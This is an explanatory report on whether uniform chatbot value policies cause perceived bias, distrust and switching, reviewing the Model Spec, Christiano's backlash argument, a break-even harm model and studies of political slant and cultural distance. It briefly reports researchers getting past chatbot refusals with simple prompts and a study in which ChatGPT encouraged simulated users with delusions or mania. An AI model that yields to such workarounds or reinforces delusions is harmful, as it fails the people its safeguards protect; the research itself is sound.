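# Uniform value policies in AI chatbots: the evidence on backlash, distrust and switching

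## What a uniform value policy is, and why it might backfire

A chatbot's value policy is the set of rules and trained habits that determine how it handles contested moral, political and cultural questions and what it refuses to do. The policy is uniform if the company applies it to all users, whatever their country, politics or religion. A few companies set the value policies for chatbots used by more than a billion people. Critics argue that a single policy will look biased to many of the groups it covers, that members of those groups will trust the product less, and that some will move to systems with weaker safeguards. If so, a strict policy could cause more harm than a looser one. This argument depends on several empirical claims, any of which could be wrong.

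### How a chatbot gets its values

A company first trains a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge amount of writing. At this stage, the model will continue whatever text it is given, including a racist rant. The company then trains it on example conversations so that it replies as an assistant, and pays people to compare pairs of replies and pick the better one. It uses those choices to train a second model to predict which replies the raters would prefer, then adjusts the chatbot until its replies score well on that prediction. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it is how the raters' tastes enter the product. If raters tend to mark down jokes about religion, the chatbot will tend to avoid such jokes, including in settings that no rater looked at.

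Raters need guidance, so developers write rules. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published its rules since 2024 as the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, a March 2026 post, reports that any employee can propose a change, dozens have contributed passages, and staff from across the company approve the result. The post also explains why smarter models still need written rules. Unlike mathematics problems, which a clever enough model can solve, questions about what is helpful or safe often have no answer that everyone would accept, and intelligence "alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make".

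The Spec ranks instructions by authority. In the October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025), a small set of "root" rules comes first, and nobody can switch these off in a conversation. Next come rules that only OpenAI can vary, for instance by the user's age, followed by instructions from developers (the outside firms that build products on the model) and then instructions from users. Guidelines that context alone can override come last. For example, a request to talk like a pirate is enough to lift the guideline against swearing, but no user instruction can lift the hard rule against helping with a bomb.

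OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions and found the same red lines and essentially the same ranking of instructions. Microsoft published a comparable document in September 2026, and Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models, which Mowshowitz reads as putting more weight on character and less on rules of action.

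A company can also steer a chatbot without retraining it, by placing hidden instructions before the conversation. OpenAI calls its own instructions system messages and acknowledges that users may not know they exist. It has promised never to use them to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. Outsiders have limited means of checking this promise, which matters for any argument about trust.

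Users see the value policy most clearly in a refusal, a reply in which the model declines all or part of a request. But they cannot tell from the refusal what caused it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully match the Spec, because training can lag behind the text, accidentally teach habits that contradict it, and carry over to new situations in unintended ways. A preachy or lopsided answer may therefore come from a rule, the raters' preferences, or a bug.

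### Severe harm, and everything else

Two of OpenAI's examples show how different the contents of a value policy can be. One is the request for help with a bomb. The other is a request for a business plan for a tobacco company, where the model violates the Spec if it demands an ethical justification before helping.

The case for a uniform policy is strong when someone asks for help building a bomb. The people the bomb would hurt have no say in which policy the bomb-maker's chatbot follows, and if any one group had a more lenient version, everyone else could get the instructions from it. The same reasoning applies to the red lines in the 2025 Spec, which cover biological and nuclear weapons, terrorism, child abuse, persecution and mass surveillance. Few political or religious communities would ask for an exemption from these.

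When a chatbot lectures someone about tobacco, the burden falls mostly on the person reading, and people disagree about whether it is a burden at all. The same is true of swearing, sexual content, jokes, and how warmly a chatbot talks about a religion or a party. OpenAI largely accepts the distinction. It says it imposes rules that limit intellectual freedom only where it thinks they are necessary for the broad range of people who use its models. McKay, in *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, interpreted an earlier revision of the Model Spec as opening up controversial topics while keeping restrictions on concrete harm.

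Uniformity still has some merit in politics. A chatbot that gave each party's supporters the unemployment figures they preferred would please more people, but fewer would learn the real figures. OpenAI therefore treats truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only an explicit instruction can change, so that the person who asks for a different factual stance can see the change. Its limits on localization, which means adapting a model to one country's norms, are similar. A user can ask the model to argue one side, but anyone who never asks gets the same default as everyone else. For that person the policy is uniform in practice, however many settings exist.

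The two kinds of rule are harder to separate than these examples suggest. When OpenAI cut most of its style guidance in 2026, "love humanity" and "be curious" no longer had their own sections, and Mowshowitz objected that loving humanity is hardly a matter of style. OpenAI's motives were also mixed, since one aim of the 2025 Spec was to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. A refusal that protects the company from embarrassment can look exactly like one that prevents someone from getting a weapon, and users who have met several refusals of the first kind may stop assuming there is a good reason for the second.

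### The claim in four links

Taken step by step, the argument that uniform policies backfire runs like this:

1. Some groups see the value policy as biased against them.
2. The perceived bias lowers their trust in the chatbot.
3. Lower trust makes some of them leave.
4. The systems they move to are less safe than the one they left.

To measure perceived bias, members of the groups concerned have to read a model's answers and judge them, preferably without knowing whose model wrote them. A questionnaire that places the model left or right of centre cannot establish how readers see it. Jonathan Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, proposes a usable standard called "maximum equal approval" in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025). Under this standard, as many people as possible on each side of a debate should find that the answer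 fairly includes their view, and the same percentage of each side should approve. Stray rejects accuracy as a sufficient test because a skilled writer can deceive with true facts alone. He also rejects the idea of an AI that has no effect on anyone's beliefs, because it would have to lie to keep people from changing their minds.

If 80% of gun-control supporters but only 45% of opponents called a chatbot's answers fair, that would support the claim of perceived bias. Figures of 80% and 78% would count against it. If both figures were 30%, the two sides would rate the chatbot equally, but it would also fail Stray's definition because less than a third of each side would call its answers fair.

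Surveys alone are weak evidence that perceived bias reduces trust in a chatbot. People who already dislike technology companies may both see more bias and trust the chatbot less, without the perceived bias causing the distrust. An experiment can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to receive slanted answers, balanced answers or refusals, then measuring their trust. It would count against the claim if participants noticed the slant but relied on the chatbot as much as before, or if they discounted its answers on immigration but still trusted it with unrelated tasks such as spreadsheets.

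Usage records are much better evidence of switching than what people tell pollsters they intend to do. OpenAI assumes that some switching happens, since its 2025 Spec gives developers wide latitude on the theory that those who restrict their users too much "will be less competitive in an open market". But people also change chatbots over price, speed and quality, so the evidence has to tie departures to the value policy. It should also distinguish people who cancel from those who keep one chatbot for work and open another for the questions the first won't answer. The second group has also switched for some requests, perhaps the ones that matter most for safety.

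To compare the safety of the chatbot people leave with the one they switch to, researchers need to give both the same dangerous requests and, ideally, collect records of actual harm. If most people who leave switch to another large company's chatbot with similar safeguards, the argument fails at this step, even if all the earlier steps are true.

Any policy will annoy somebody, so we learn little from the annoyance a uniform one causes unless we compare it with varied policies. A chatbot that gave conservatives and progressives different answers might strike both as flattering them, and news that a company sorts its users by politics could reduce trust in it more than a single bland default would. The cleanest study would give some users the uniform policy and others a choice of several on the same model, then track approval, trust, departures and misuse in both groups. It would also hold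 strictness constant, because either kind of policy can be strict or permissive, and in much of the public argument people treat complaints about too many refusals as complaints about uniformity.

### Christiano's early warning

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a version of this worry in a 2022 post, *AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications*, soon after ChatGPT appeared. By alignment he meant the technical problem of building AI systems that try to do what their designers want. He said he cared about it mainly because of the risk of an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction, which he put at around 10–20%. Companies were using alignment techniques to make their products "extremely conservative and inoffensive", and he feared that people frustrated by these products would turn against alignment itself.

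In Christiano's account, the harm is political and, unlike in the four links above, nobody has to leave for a dangerous system. The public comes to think of alignment as a corporate taste for blandness, so efforts to keep developers from deploying systems that might kill everyone lose support. Christiano was careful not to fault the companies, whose choices he called tricky. He wanted developers to decide for themselves whether their systems produce sexual content or talk about current events, and customers to be free to choose among them.

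In a reply post, Stephen Casper disputed the separation of existential safety from work on more immediate problems, but not the fear of backlash. If Casper is right, it becomes harder to tell an irritated public that the two kinds of work are unrelated.

The comments under Christiano's post showed some of the confusion he described. One reader complained that alignment had turned into forcing AI to express the correct politics. Christiano replied that even in the work on ChatGPT, honesty and helpfulness each mattered more than political correctness. Another reader suggested that OpenAI state in the interface that ChatGPT follows the preferences of raters OpenAI had selected, so that users could direct their anger at the company. Otherwise, this reader feared, frustrated people might give up on aligning their own models with anything, even with themselves. This fear is close to the claim about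 less safe destinations, but it is a conjecture.

### The Stable Diffusion 2.0 episode

Another commenter thought the backlash had already begun, and pointed to the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability AI released version 2.0 in November 2022, barely three months after the original, according to Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*. The model was open-weight, meaning that anyone could download its internal parameters and modify them. The company had removed sexually explicit pictures from the new version's training data. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, gave child protection as the reason, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. He said an open model could not safely learn from both pornography and pictures of children, so one of the two had to be removed.

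Some users called this censorship. A group called Unstable Diffusion planned a crowdfunding campaign for models without restrictions. The commenter under Christiano's post knew of someone who had bought a machine with four A100s (expensive chips for AI training) because of the incident, and had heard rumours of a second such machine.

The episode is suggestive but weak evidence. A few skilled and motivated people responded to a restriction by setting out to build their own systems, as the critics predict, but the episode doesn't show what share of ordinary users did anything similar. Some of the anger may have been about quality, since the new version also seemed to draw people worse, presumably because the filter had removed many harmless pictures of them. Leaving was also unusually easy, because Mostaque himself encouraged users to add whatever they missed by further training.

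Artnet News reported that version 2.0 prevented images in the style of certain artists and photorealistic images of celebrities, and users suspected deliberate suppression. According to The Decoder, Mostaque said the company had replaced the component that matches words to pictures. The old component, from OpenAI, had learned from data full of artists and celebrities, unlike the new one. If that is correct, users mistook a technical change for a policy. Many of those affected by the filter on explicit images also took it as an attack on artistic freedom, although it was a measure against one of the gravest harms.

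### Would enough choice prevent a backlash?

The most probing objection in the comments was economic. The commenter argued that if most customers can find an AI that suits them well enough, they have no reason for a backlash. Trouble should arise only if economies of scale leave just a few large companies in the market, all of them too cautious for many users. In that case, people would be right to worry about concentrated power, and not obviously wrong to direct some of that worry at alignment, the technique that lets a few developers control what their systems do.

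Christiano did not accept that a choice of AIs would settle the matter. He compared it to the position of someone who finds most house interiors ugly. They can end up in a house they like but still resent how hard they had to search, and still spend evenings in other people's ugly houses. He added that people also get angry about political matters that don't affect them. He granted that the backlash would be bigger if all AIs behaved in the disliked way than if only some did. The commenter then suggested that developers might compete on price but still instil the same ideology in their models. Christiano thought this would probably be illegal if the companies did it because of their own preferences, and would at least make them a political target.

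Both could be right, because they concern different outcomes. A wide choice of chatbots gives an unhappy customer less reason to stay angry, and it also makes leaving easier. For safety, then, the quality of the alternatives matters more than their number. If the market offered a dozen chatbots with good safeguards and differing outlooks, even heavy switching would do little damage.

### A break-even test

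Some simple algebra shows how much switching it would take for a strict policy to defeat its own purpose. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration. Let *a* be the expected harm per user under a lenient policy, *b* the smaller harm under a strict one, and *c* the harm on the alternative system. Let *m* be the share of users who move to that system because of the strictness. The average harm under the lenient policy is simply *a*. Under the strict policy a share 1 − *m* stays and causes harm *b*, while a share *m* leaves and causes harm *c*, so the average is

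(1 − *m*)*b* + *mc* = *b* + *m*(*c* − *b*).

As long as *c* is greater than *b*, this is less than *a* only if

*m* < (*a* − *b*) / (*c* − *b*).

If *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *c* = 10 harmful incidents per 10,000 users, the limit is 1/9, or about 11%. With a million users, the lenient policy leads to 200 incidents. If 5% leave under the strict policy, there are 95 incidents among those who stay and 50 among those who leave. The total, 145, is lower than under the lenient policy. If 20% leave, the total is 80 plus 200, or 280, which is higher than under the lenient policy.

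The calculation so far treats the people who leave as average users, which they may well not be. Someone who wants help with a crime has more reason to look for a compliant system than someone who wants help with a cover letter. If those who leave are *r* times as risky as the average user on every system, the limit becomes (*a* − *b*) / (*r*(*c* − *b*)). With *r* = 5, it falls from 11% to about 2%. The 11% is therefore a limit on the share of total risk that leaves, however many people account for it. If the people who leave are instead mostly law-abiding users tired of being lectured, and half as risky as average, the limit on how many can leave rises to 22%.

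| Illustrative case | *a* | *b* | *c* | *r* | Largest share that can leave before strictness backfires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 11% |
| Those who leave are five times as risky | 2 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 2.2% |
| The alternative is only slightly worse than the lenient policy | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| The strict rule prevents little harm | 1.1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1.1% |

The last row is relevant to the difference between bombs and tobacco. A rule that blocks weapon-making instructions may create a wide gap between *a* and *b*, so it can reduce harm even if a fair number of users leave. A rule about tone or political caution prevents few incidents of this sort, so even a few users leaving for a much worse system can cancel its benefit. Defenders of such rules would reply, fairly, that insult and misinformation are harms too, and that counting them widens the gap. But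 this requires deciding what counts as harm, which is one of the things users disagree about.

Only people who pass through all four links belong in *m*. If 40% of users see bias, half of those trust the chatbot less, a tenth of those leave because of it, and a quarter of those who leave end up on the less safe system, then *m* is 0.5% of all users. That is far below the 11% limit in the starting case, and still below the limit if those who leave are five times as risky as average. If they are twenty-five times as risky, the limit is about 0.44%, so the strict policy does more harm than good.

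## Whether chatbots lean politically, and whether users notice

Researchers and journalists have tested the politics of chatbots many times, and most have found that the chatbots lean left of the American centre. Their results differ on how strong the lean is, which company's model leans most, and whether ordinary users encounter it. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they measured it.

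### Questionnaires

The easiest way to measure a chatbot's political lean is to give it a political questionnaire. The researcher asks the model to agree or disagree with statements about taxes, crime or immigration, then plots the total on a chart. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) used this method to place 26 models on two axes, one for economic policy and one running from libertarian to authoritarian.

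Political questionnaires are quick and easy to repeat, but few users ever ask a chatbot to choose from a list of answers. Rozado (2025) made this objection in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, and added that every questionnaire has its own bias because its writer decides where the centre lies. Questionnaires also leave out the most cautious value policies, since a model that refuses to answer gets no score. When researchers gave chatbots two political quizzes for Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer, while the other chatbots' guardrails were easy to get around.

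A Danish study from 2026 shows that a model's questionnaire score can be a poor guide to the advice it gives. Stephanie Brandl of the University of Copenhagen and two colleagues tested models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families in February and March, close to a general election. They used the statements that a Danish news site puts to parliamentary candidates. Every model placed at or left of the centre, near parties such as the Social Democrats, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice*.

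Brandl's team then created fictitious voters from real candidates' answers and asked the models which party each voter should choose. The models recommended three parties disproportionately often: the far-left Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates, and Liberal Alliance, a right-wing party that wants lower taxes. Some models never ranked the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first for any voter. A left-of-centre score would not have predicted the excess recommendations for Liberal Alliance. A lack of knowledge about Danish politics might explain them as well as ideology does, because the models learn mostly from English-language and typically American sources, and the researchers don't know how much the models have learned about Denmark's parties.

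### Scoring what the model writes

A second method is to let the model write freely and then score the text. Rozado used three versions of it on twenty chatbot models. For the first, he collected 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats in Congress use far more than Republicans do, such as "gun violence", and 1,000 that Republicans use far more, such as "balanced budget". He then counted both kinds in thousands of the models' policy recommendations and comments on public figures. As a check, he ran the same count on a million news articles from 48 outlets, and the results correlated strongly (0.80) with existing ratings of the outlets' bias.

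All the chatbots wrote more like Democrats. Rozado acknowledges that this may be partly an artefact, because "health insurance" could be more common in ordinary English than "fiscal year". For the other two measures, he had a small OpenAI model label each policy recommendation as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, and rate how warmly the chatbots wrote about 290 politicians, judges and journalists. Both showed a lean to the left. When he combined the three measures with questionnaire results, Google's Gemini 1.5 models were the most slanted of the twenty, and an early version of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, was the second least slanted.

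Some testers look for faults other than political lean. Vetto, a firm that runs its own chatbot tests, scored long conversations about Brazil's 2026 election. It checked whether the model kept its position when a user pressed it, declined to endorse anyone, and challenged a user who insisted that the only choice was between Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro. A chatbot with no lean could fail this test by giving in to users on either side.

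### Asking readers

A phrase count will miss a condescending tone, and neither method measures perceived slant. For that, somebody has to ask the readers.

In 2025 Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College, with Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford, measured perceived political slant in chatbot answers on a large scale. Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture* describes the procedure. The researchers put politically contentious questions to each model, then asked a representative sample of Americans whether the answers were slanted and, if so, which way. A model's score is the average of their ratings.

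Here is an invented example. Four readers each see two unlabelled answers, from models A and B, to the question whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. A mark of −1 means "slanted left", 0 means "not slanted" and +1 means "slanted right". With *n* readers, where *r*ᵢ is the mark from reader *i*, the score is

slant = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ) / *n*.

| Reader | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
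|---|---|---|---|
| First Democrat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second Democrat | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| First Republican | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Second Republican | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Average | −0.75 | −0.25 | −0.5 |

Both models score left of zero, and A scores further left than B. The second Republican may see left-wing bias everywhere. Because readers see the answers in pairs, such a reader would lower both scores by the same amount, so the gap between the models would still be accurate even if the scores were not.

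The results also need to be broken down by party, because an average can hide disagreement between the parties. If both Democrats had marked an answer +1 and both Republicans −1, it would score zero, the same as an answer in which nobody saw any slant. The first answer would fail Stray's standard of equal approval.

### What ten thousand Americans saw

Westwood and his colleagues collected 180,126 assessments from 10,007 people, or about 18 each. The assessments covered 24 models and 30 political topics, or roughly 250 for each model on each topic if they were spread evenly. The models came from eight companies, according to Stanford's business school. The researchers added some questions that respondents said they would ask. Respondents did not know which model had written each response.

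Readers saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Stanford GSB reports that they saw a left-wing slant in nearly every model's answers on 18 of the 30 questions, and that one widely used model leaned left on 24. In a breakdown of the results by company, readers rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*.

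Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats or independents did, though the parties agreed more than one might expect. In a later run with models available by late summer 2025, Hall found that even Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five major models. Readers placed Grok furthest to the left, and only Gemini had no noticeable lean.

This is nearly the reverse of Rozado's ranking from January 2025, in which Gemini did worst and Grok did well. Both companies had since replaced their models, and the two teams measured different things, so we cannot tell how much of the reversal is a real change. Chatbot bias rankings go out of date quickly and should always be reported with their methods.

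Hall also reports that Republicans rated the quality of right-slanted answers more highly than other readers did, and Democrats did the same for left-slanted ones. But all three groups rated answers without a slant much higher than slanted ones. This is evidence against the idea that each side mainly wants a chatbot that agrees with it, at least when people are judging answers in a survey and have no stake in them.

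The survey shows that Americans can see a political lean in chatbots' answers when researchers ask them about slant, but it didn't measure how many notice one unprompted. Someone who asks a chatbot about rent control may never think about whether the answer is slanted.

### The effect of asking for neutrality

The researchers also tried to reduce the slant by adding a short instruction telling the models to take a neutral stance. The models' answers became more ambivalent, and readers saw less slant in them. According to Polarization Research Lab, the change was largest among Republicans, and reported satisfaction rose. Republicans also said they were modestly more interested in using the models in future.

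This is the study's most useful result for the argument about backlash, and it gives some support to both sides. It supports the critics because the group that saw the most slant became more willing to use the product when the slant shrank. But the increase was small, and the researchers measured only stated interest, not use. The remedy was also a uniform policy. Perceived slant fell even though everyone got the same instruction, with no separate Republican or Democratic editions.

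### Facts that look slanted

When a score is based on readers' impressions, a model can score worse for giving a correct answer. If a model says that vaccines do not cause autism and a third of readers mark the answer as slanted, its score gets worse. A company could then improve the score by making the model vague about vaccines.

Westwood and his colleagues do not think their findings come from users mistaking facts for bias. Their topics mostly involve trade-offs between values, such as whether to keep the death penalty, which facts alone cannot settle. Democrats, Republicans and independents also saw slant on many topics. I think most readers would find the Democrats' ratings the stronger argument, since Democrats have little reason to mistake a fact that suits their side for left-wing bias. The researchers caution, though, that perceived slant is only one of several things a company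 or government should consider.

In Hall's example of neutrality going wrong, a user asked Gemini in February 2024 whether Hitler or Elon Musk, with his memes, had done more harm to society, and the model replied that it was up to each individual to decide. Google quickly fixed that response. A company that trained its model only for a low slant score would risk producing more answers like this.

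### The Washington Post's test in 2026

In June 2026 the Washington Post adapted the academics' questions to test which side's arguments each chatbot answer contained (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly every question and only right-leaning arguments on one. Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers. Fox News put ChatGPT's left-leaning share at 80% (Wulfsohn, 2026, *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds*).

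The test also included Grok, Claude, DeepSeek and Arya, according to *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* (Vivek, 2026). Arya comes from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. Schaul reported that even models marketed as conservative used left-leaning arguments more often on average. The Post disclosed that it has a content partnership with OpenAI, whose model had one of the least flattering results.

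Counting the arguments in an answer is a stricter test of bias than asking readers, because an answer that makes only the case for abolishing the death penalty counts as one-sided even if no reader objects. But the two methods agree about Gemini, and both show that OpenAI's models lean left, which makes these findings more credible than if they came from one method alone.

### Forcing a choice of candidate

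Four months later, the direction of the lean seemed to depend on the company. Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7, both with web search, whom to vote for in the midterm elections. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) quotes the prompt, which told the model to name one candidate and added, "Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding."

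*AI也有政黨傾向？* (roughly, "Does AI have party leanings too?"; 林, 2026), which is in Chinese, gives the most detailed account of the numbers. Convovo asked each model about 479 races three times each, for a total of 1,437 answers per model.

| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refused to choose | 313 | 375 |
| Anything else | 13 | 24 |

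When the models named a major-party candidate, GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time. These figures made the news, and some outlets overstated them. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026), for example, reported a share of answers as a share of races. Across all answers, including refusals, GPT named a Democrat 75% of the time and Grok named a Republican 66% of the time, which is still a very large split. The models agreed in fewer than one race in ten, and GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts.

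Web searches may account for much of why Grok recommends Republicans, even though readers placed it furthest left in 2025 and it still leaned left in the Post's test. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. GPT's results came largely from Wikipedia, Reddit and news outlets. GPT also searched more for candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok searched more for immigration, taxes and crime.

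Parikh then turned search off for a sample of 30 races and gave the models the candidates' names. GPT still chose the Democrat in 24 of them. Grok refused to choose in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is in the trained model, while Grok's comes from what it searches for. 林 reports that in a larger version with all 479 races, Grok refused all three times in 441 races and GPT did so in 43.

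That conclusion is plausible but not secure. By supplying names and parties, Parikh changed two things at once. Every request to Grok also included about 1,240 tokens (fragments of text) that the researchers had not written and could not read, and these may have been instructions. *US-Zwischenwahlen*, an article in the German science magazine Spektrum, attributes the slant in general to the choice of sources and topics, but that doesn't fit GPT, which still leaned without any search. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced the sources five models used on the Senate races and found that Grok drew heavily on the New York Times, so reliance on conservative websites cannot be the whole explanation.

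### Developer access and the chat app

OpenAI objected to Convovo testing both models through an API, which developers use to connect their own software to a model. "The API doesn't reflect the experience people have when they ask ChatGPT questions", a spokesperson said, as quoted by Bot Mutiny. The company also objected to the prompt, which had explicitly demanded a recommendation. Convovo's own results support the objection to the API, since the ChatGPT and Grok apps both refused to answer the same question. SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, did not respond in time for the original news report.

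A chat app adds hidden instructions, filters, memory of earlier conversations and its own rules about when to search, any of which can change the model's answer. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on behaviour other than political lean. They held 56 conversations of twenty turns each, in which another AI model played a user with conspiracy theories or signs of mania, and graded how far ChatGPT encouraged the user. Half the conversations went through the app and half through the API, using versions that OpenAI provides for studying how the app behaves.

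Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app, where it referred users to outside help forty times as often. With ChatGPT-5 the gap was smaller, and the app did worse. When they tested the same API version again two months later, its behaviour had completely reversed.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, found that results differed between the API and the app across seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On one of their nine tests, which measures social stereotyping, GPT 5.4 Thinking did better than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% against 91.5%) but worse in the app (90.8% against 93.9%). The researchers tried to imitate the apps by adding hidden instructions that had circulated publicly, but this narrowed the average accuracy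 gap across the tests only from 6.5 to 6.4 percentage points.

OpenAI is therefore right that nobody should read the 97% as a description of ChatGPT. But neither team tested political leaning, and the gaps they found went in both directions, so their work gives no reason to assume that the app is more neutral than the API. The same doubt applies to the Post's results, because it also tested the models behind the chatbots.

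Parikh also got past the apps' refusals with simple prompts, and the resulting recommendations largely matched the earlier ones. NPR reported on the eve of the election that chatbots were recommending candidates to voters (McQue, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, 2026). Outright recommendations seem to be rare in ordinary use. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) counted them in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice in real users' ChatGPT accounts.

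So most people who ask ChatGPT to pick a candidate will not get a name. If they encounter the lean, it will be in the arguments ChatGPT presents on an issue, which is what the reader ratings and the Post's test examined. The API result is more directly relevant to people who use other companies' products built on the same model, since those products may lack the app's refusals.

### When companies test themselves

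In late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published tests of their models' politics and reported that the models were not ideologically biased. Each company wrote a structured set of political prompts, ran them through its models and had an AI system score the answers. Hall describes this approach as serious and methodologically thoughtful. OpenAI separated five kinds of bias. Anthropic made "even-handedness" its goal and released its materials so that others could run the test. Its safety report for Claude Opus 4.5 covers even-handedness, the model's ability to present opposing views, and how often it refuses.

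Hall mainly objects that each company used its own model as the judge. A model that picked up a slant in training may not detect it in an answer, and Hall and his colleagues found that AI ratings of political bias often differ from Americans' ratings of the same text. He also doubts that the public would accept a company's grading of itself, however careful.

The first of these complaints also applies to many independent tests. Rozado used an OpenAI model as a judge, and Princeton researchers in the Algorithms+Elections Project used one model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Automated scoring is cheap enough to repeat with every new model, while surveys of ten thousand people are too expensive for that. As a sensible compromise, researchers could have readers from each party score a sample of the same answers and publish how far the model's scores differ from theirs.

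The companies' results conflict with the outside ones. OpenAI maintains that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction", and its Model Spec makes objectivity the default. The Post found that the model behind ChatGPT argued one side almost every time. Different prompts and definitions of bias could explain some of the conflict, but a good score on the company's own test will not reassure a user who has just seen a one-sided answer about gun control.

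### One shared policy or several rival ones

In 2025 the chatbot market looked close to politically uniform. Readers rated nearly all the models from eight companies as left-leaning, including one from a company whose owner campaigns against "woke" AI. In June 2026 the Washington Post still found that every model it tested leaned left, as Schorr (2026) noted in *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*.

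There is no sign that the companies agreed on this lean. More likely, they trained their models on similar text and then in similar ways. Rozado found a milder lean in models that had not yet been trained to act as assistants, which suggests that this training adds to it. But he warns that such models often write incoherently, which makes any lean harder to measure. If he is right, the shared lean comes largely from training, and no company wrote it into its rules.

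The companies differ much more in what they have built around that habit. Google's model usually gives both sides. Grok picks Republicans when it can search, and mostly declines to choose when it can't. Brookings reports that newer models on conservative social media sites are dividing the field further, though their performance is uneven. Each product still applies one default to all its users, so the result is a handful of competing uniform policies.

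A Republican who finds ChatGPT one-sided can therefore already get a different outlook from another large company's chatbot. There is good evidence that users perceive bias, at least in the United States, and it is strongest for Republicans. It is much less clear that this perception comes from giving everyone the same default, since Gemini does that too, and readers in both parties saw less slant in it than in its rivals.

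## Cultural distance between chatbots and their users around the world

Nearly all the research on perceived slant comes from the United States. An answer about divorce or respect for authority could seem fair to both American parties and still sound foreign to a reader in Jordan or Nigeria. If critics are right that a gap in values is enough to make people distrust a chatbot, trust should be lowest in the countries whose values are furthest from the chatbot's. Researchers have measured the gap many times, and pollsters have measured trust in AI by country, but the two sets of results together don't show this pattern.

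### Placing a model on a map of values

Most of these studies use the World Values Survey, in which large samples of people in 120 countries and territories answer the same questions about religion, family, authority and trust. Researchers ask a chatbot some of these questions and compare its answers with those from each country.

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, placed countries and models on the same map using ten questions, including how important God is in the respondent's life and whether abortion can be justified. A country's answers tend to go together. Where most people call God very important, most also take pride in their nation and disapprove of abortion. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used this pattern to reduce the ten answers to two scores, which are the map's axes. One runs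 from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, such as personal freedom and tolerance of minorities.

The distance score is the length of the straight line between the two points. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 3 on self-expression and 1 on secular values, while country A is at (2.4, 1.8) and country B at (−1, −2). Then

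distance to A = √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1

distance to B = √(4² + 3²) = 5.

The model is five times as far from B as from A. The score doesn't show direction, so a country much more religious than the model and one much less religious can be equally far away. It also treats each country as a single average person, who may resemble hardly anyone in a country split evenly between the devout and the secular.

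### The early findings

The first large studies found that models' answers were closest to those of Western publics. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, put 2,556 survey questions to a model from Anthropic, where they worked. They scored how closely the probability the model gave each answer option matched the share of a country's respondents who chose it, with 1 meaning an exact match. The model came closest to the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

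The model's answers could differ widely even from those of the country it most resembled. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%. In the human surveys, 41% of Americans chose the economy, as did 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians. The model was closer to the Americans than to the Russians, but far more one-sided than either.

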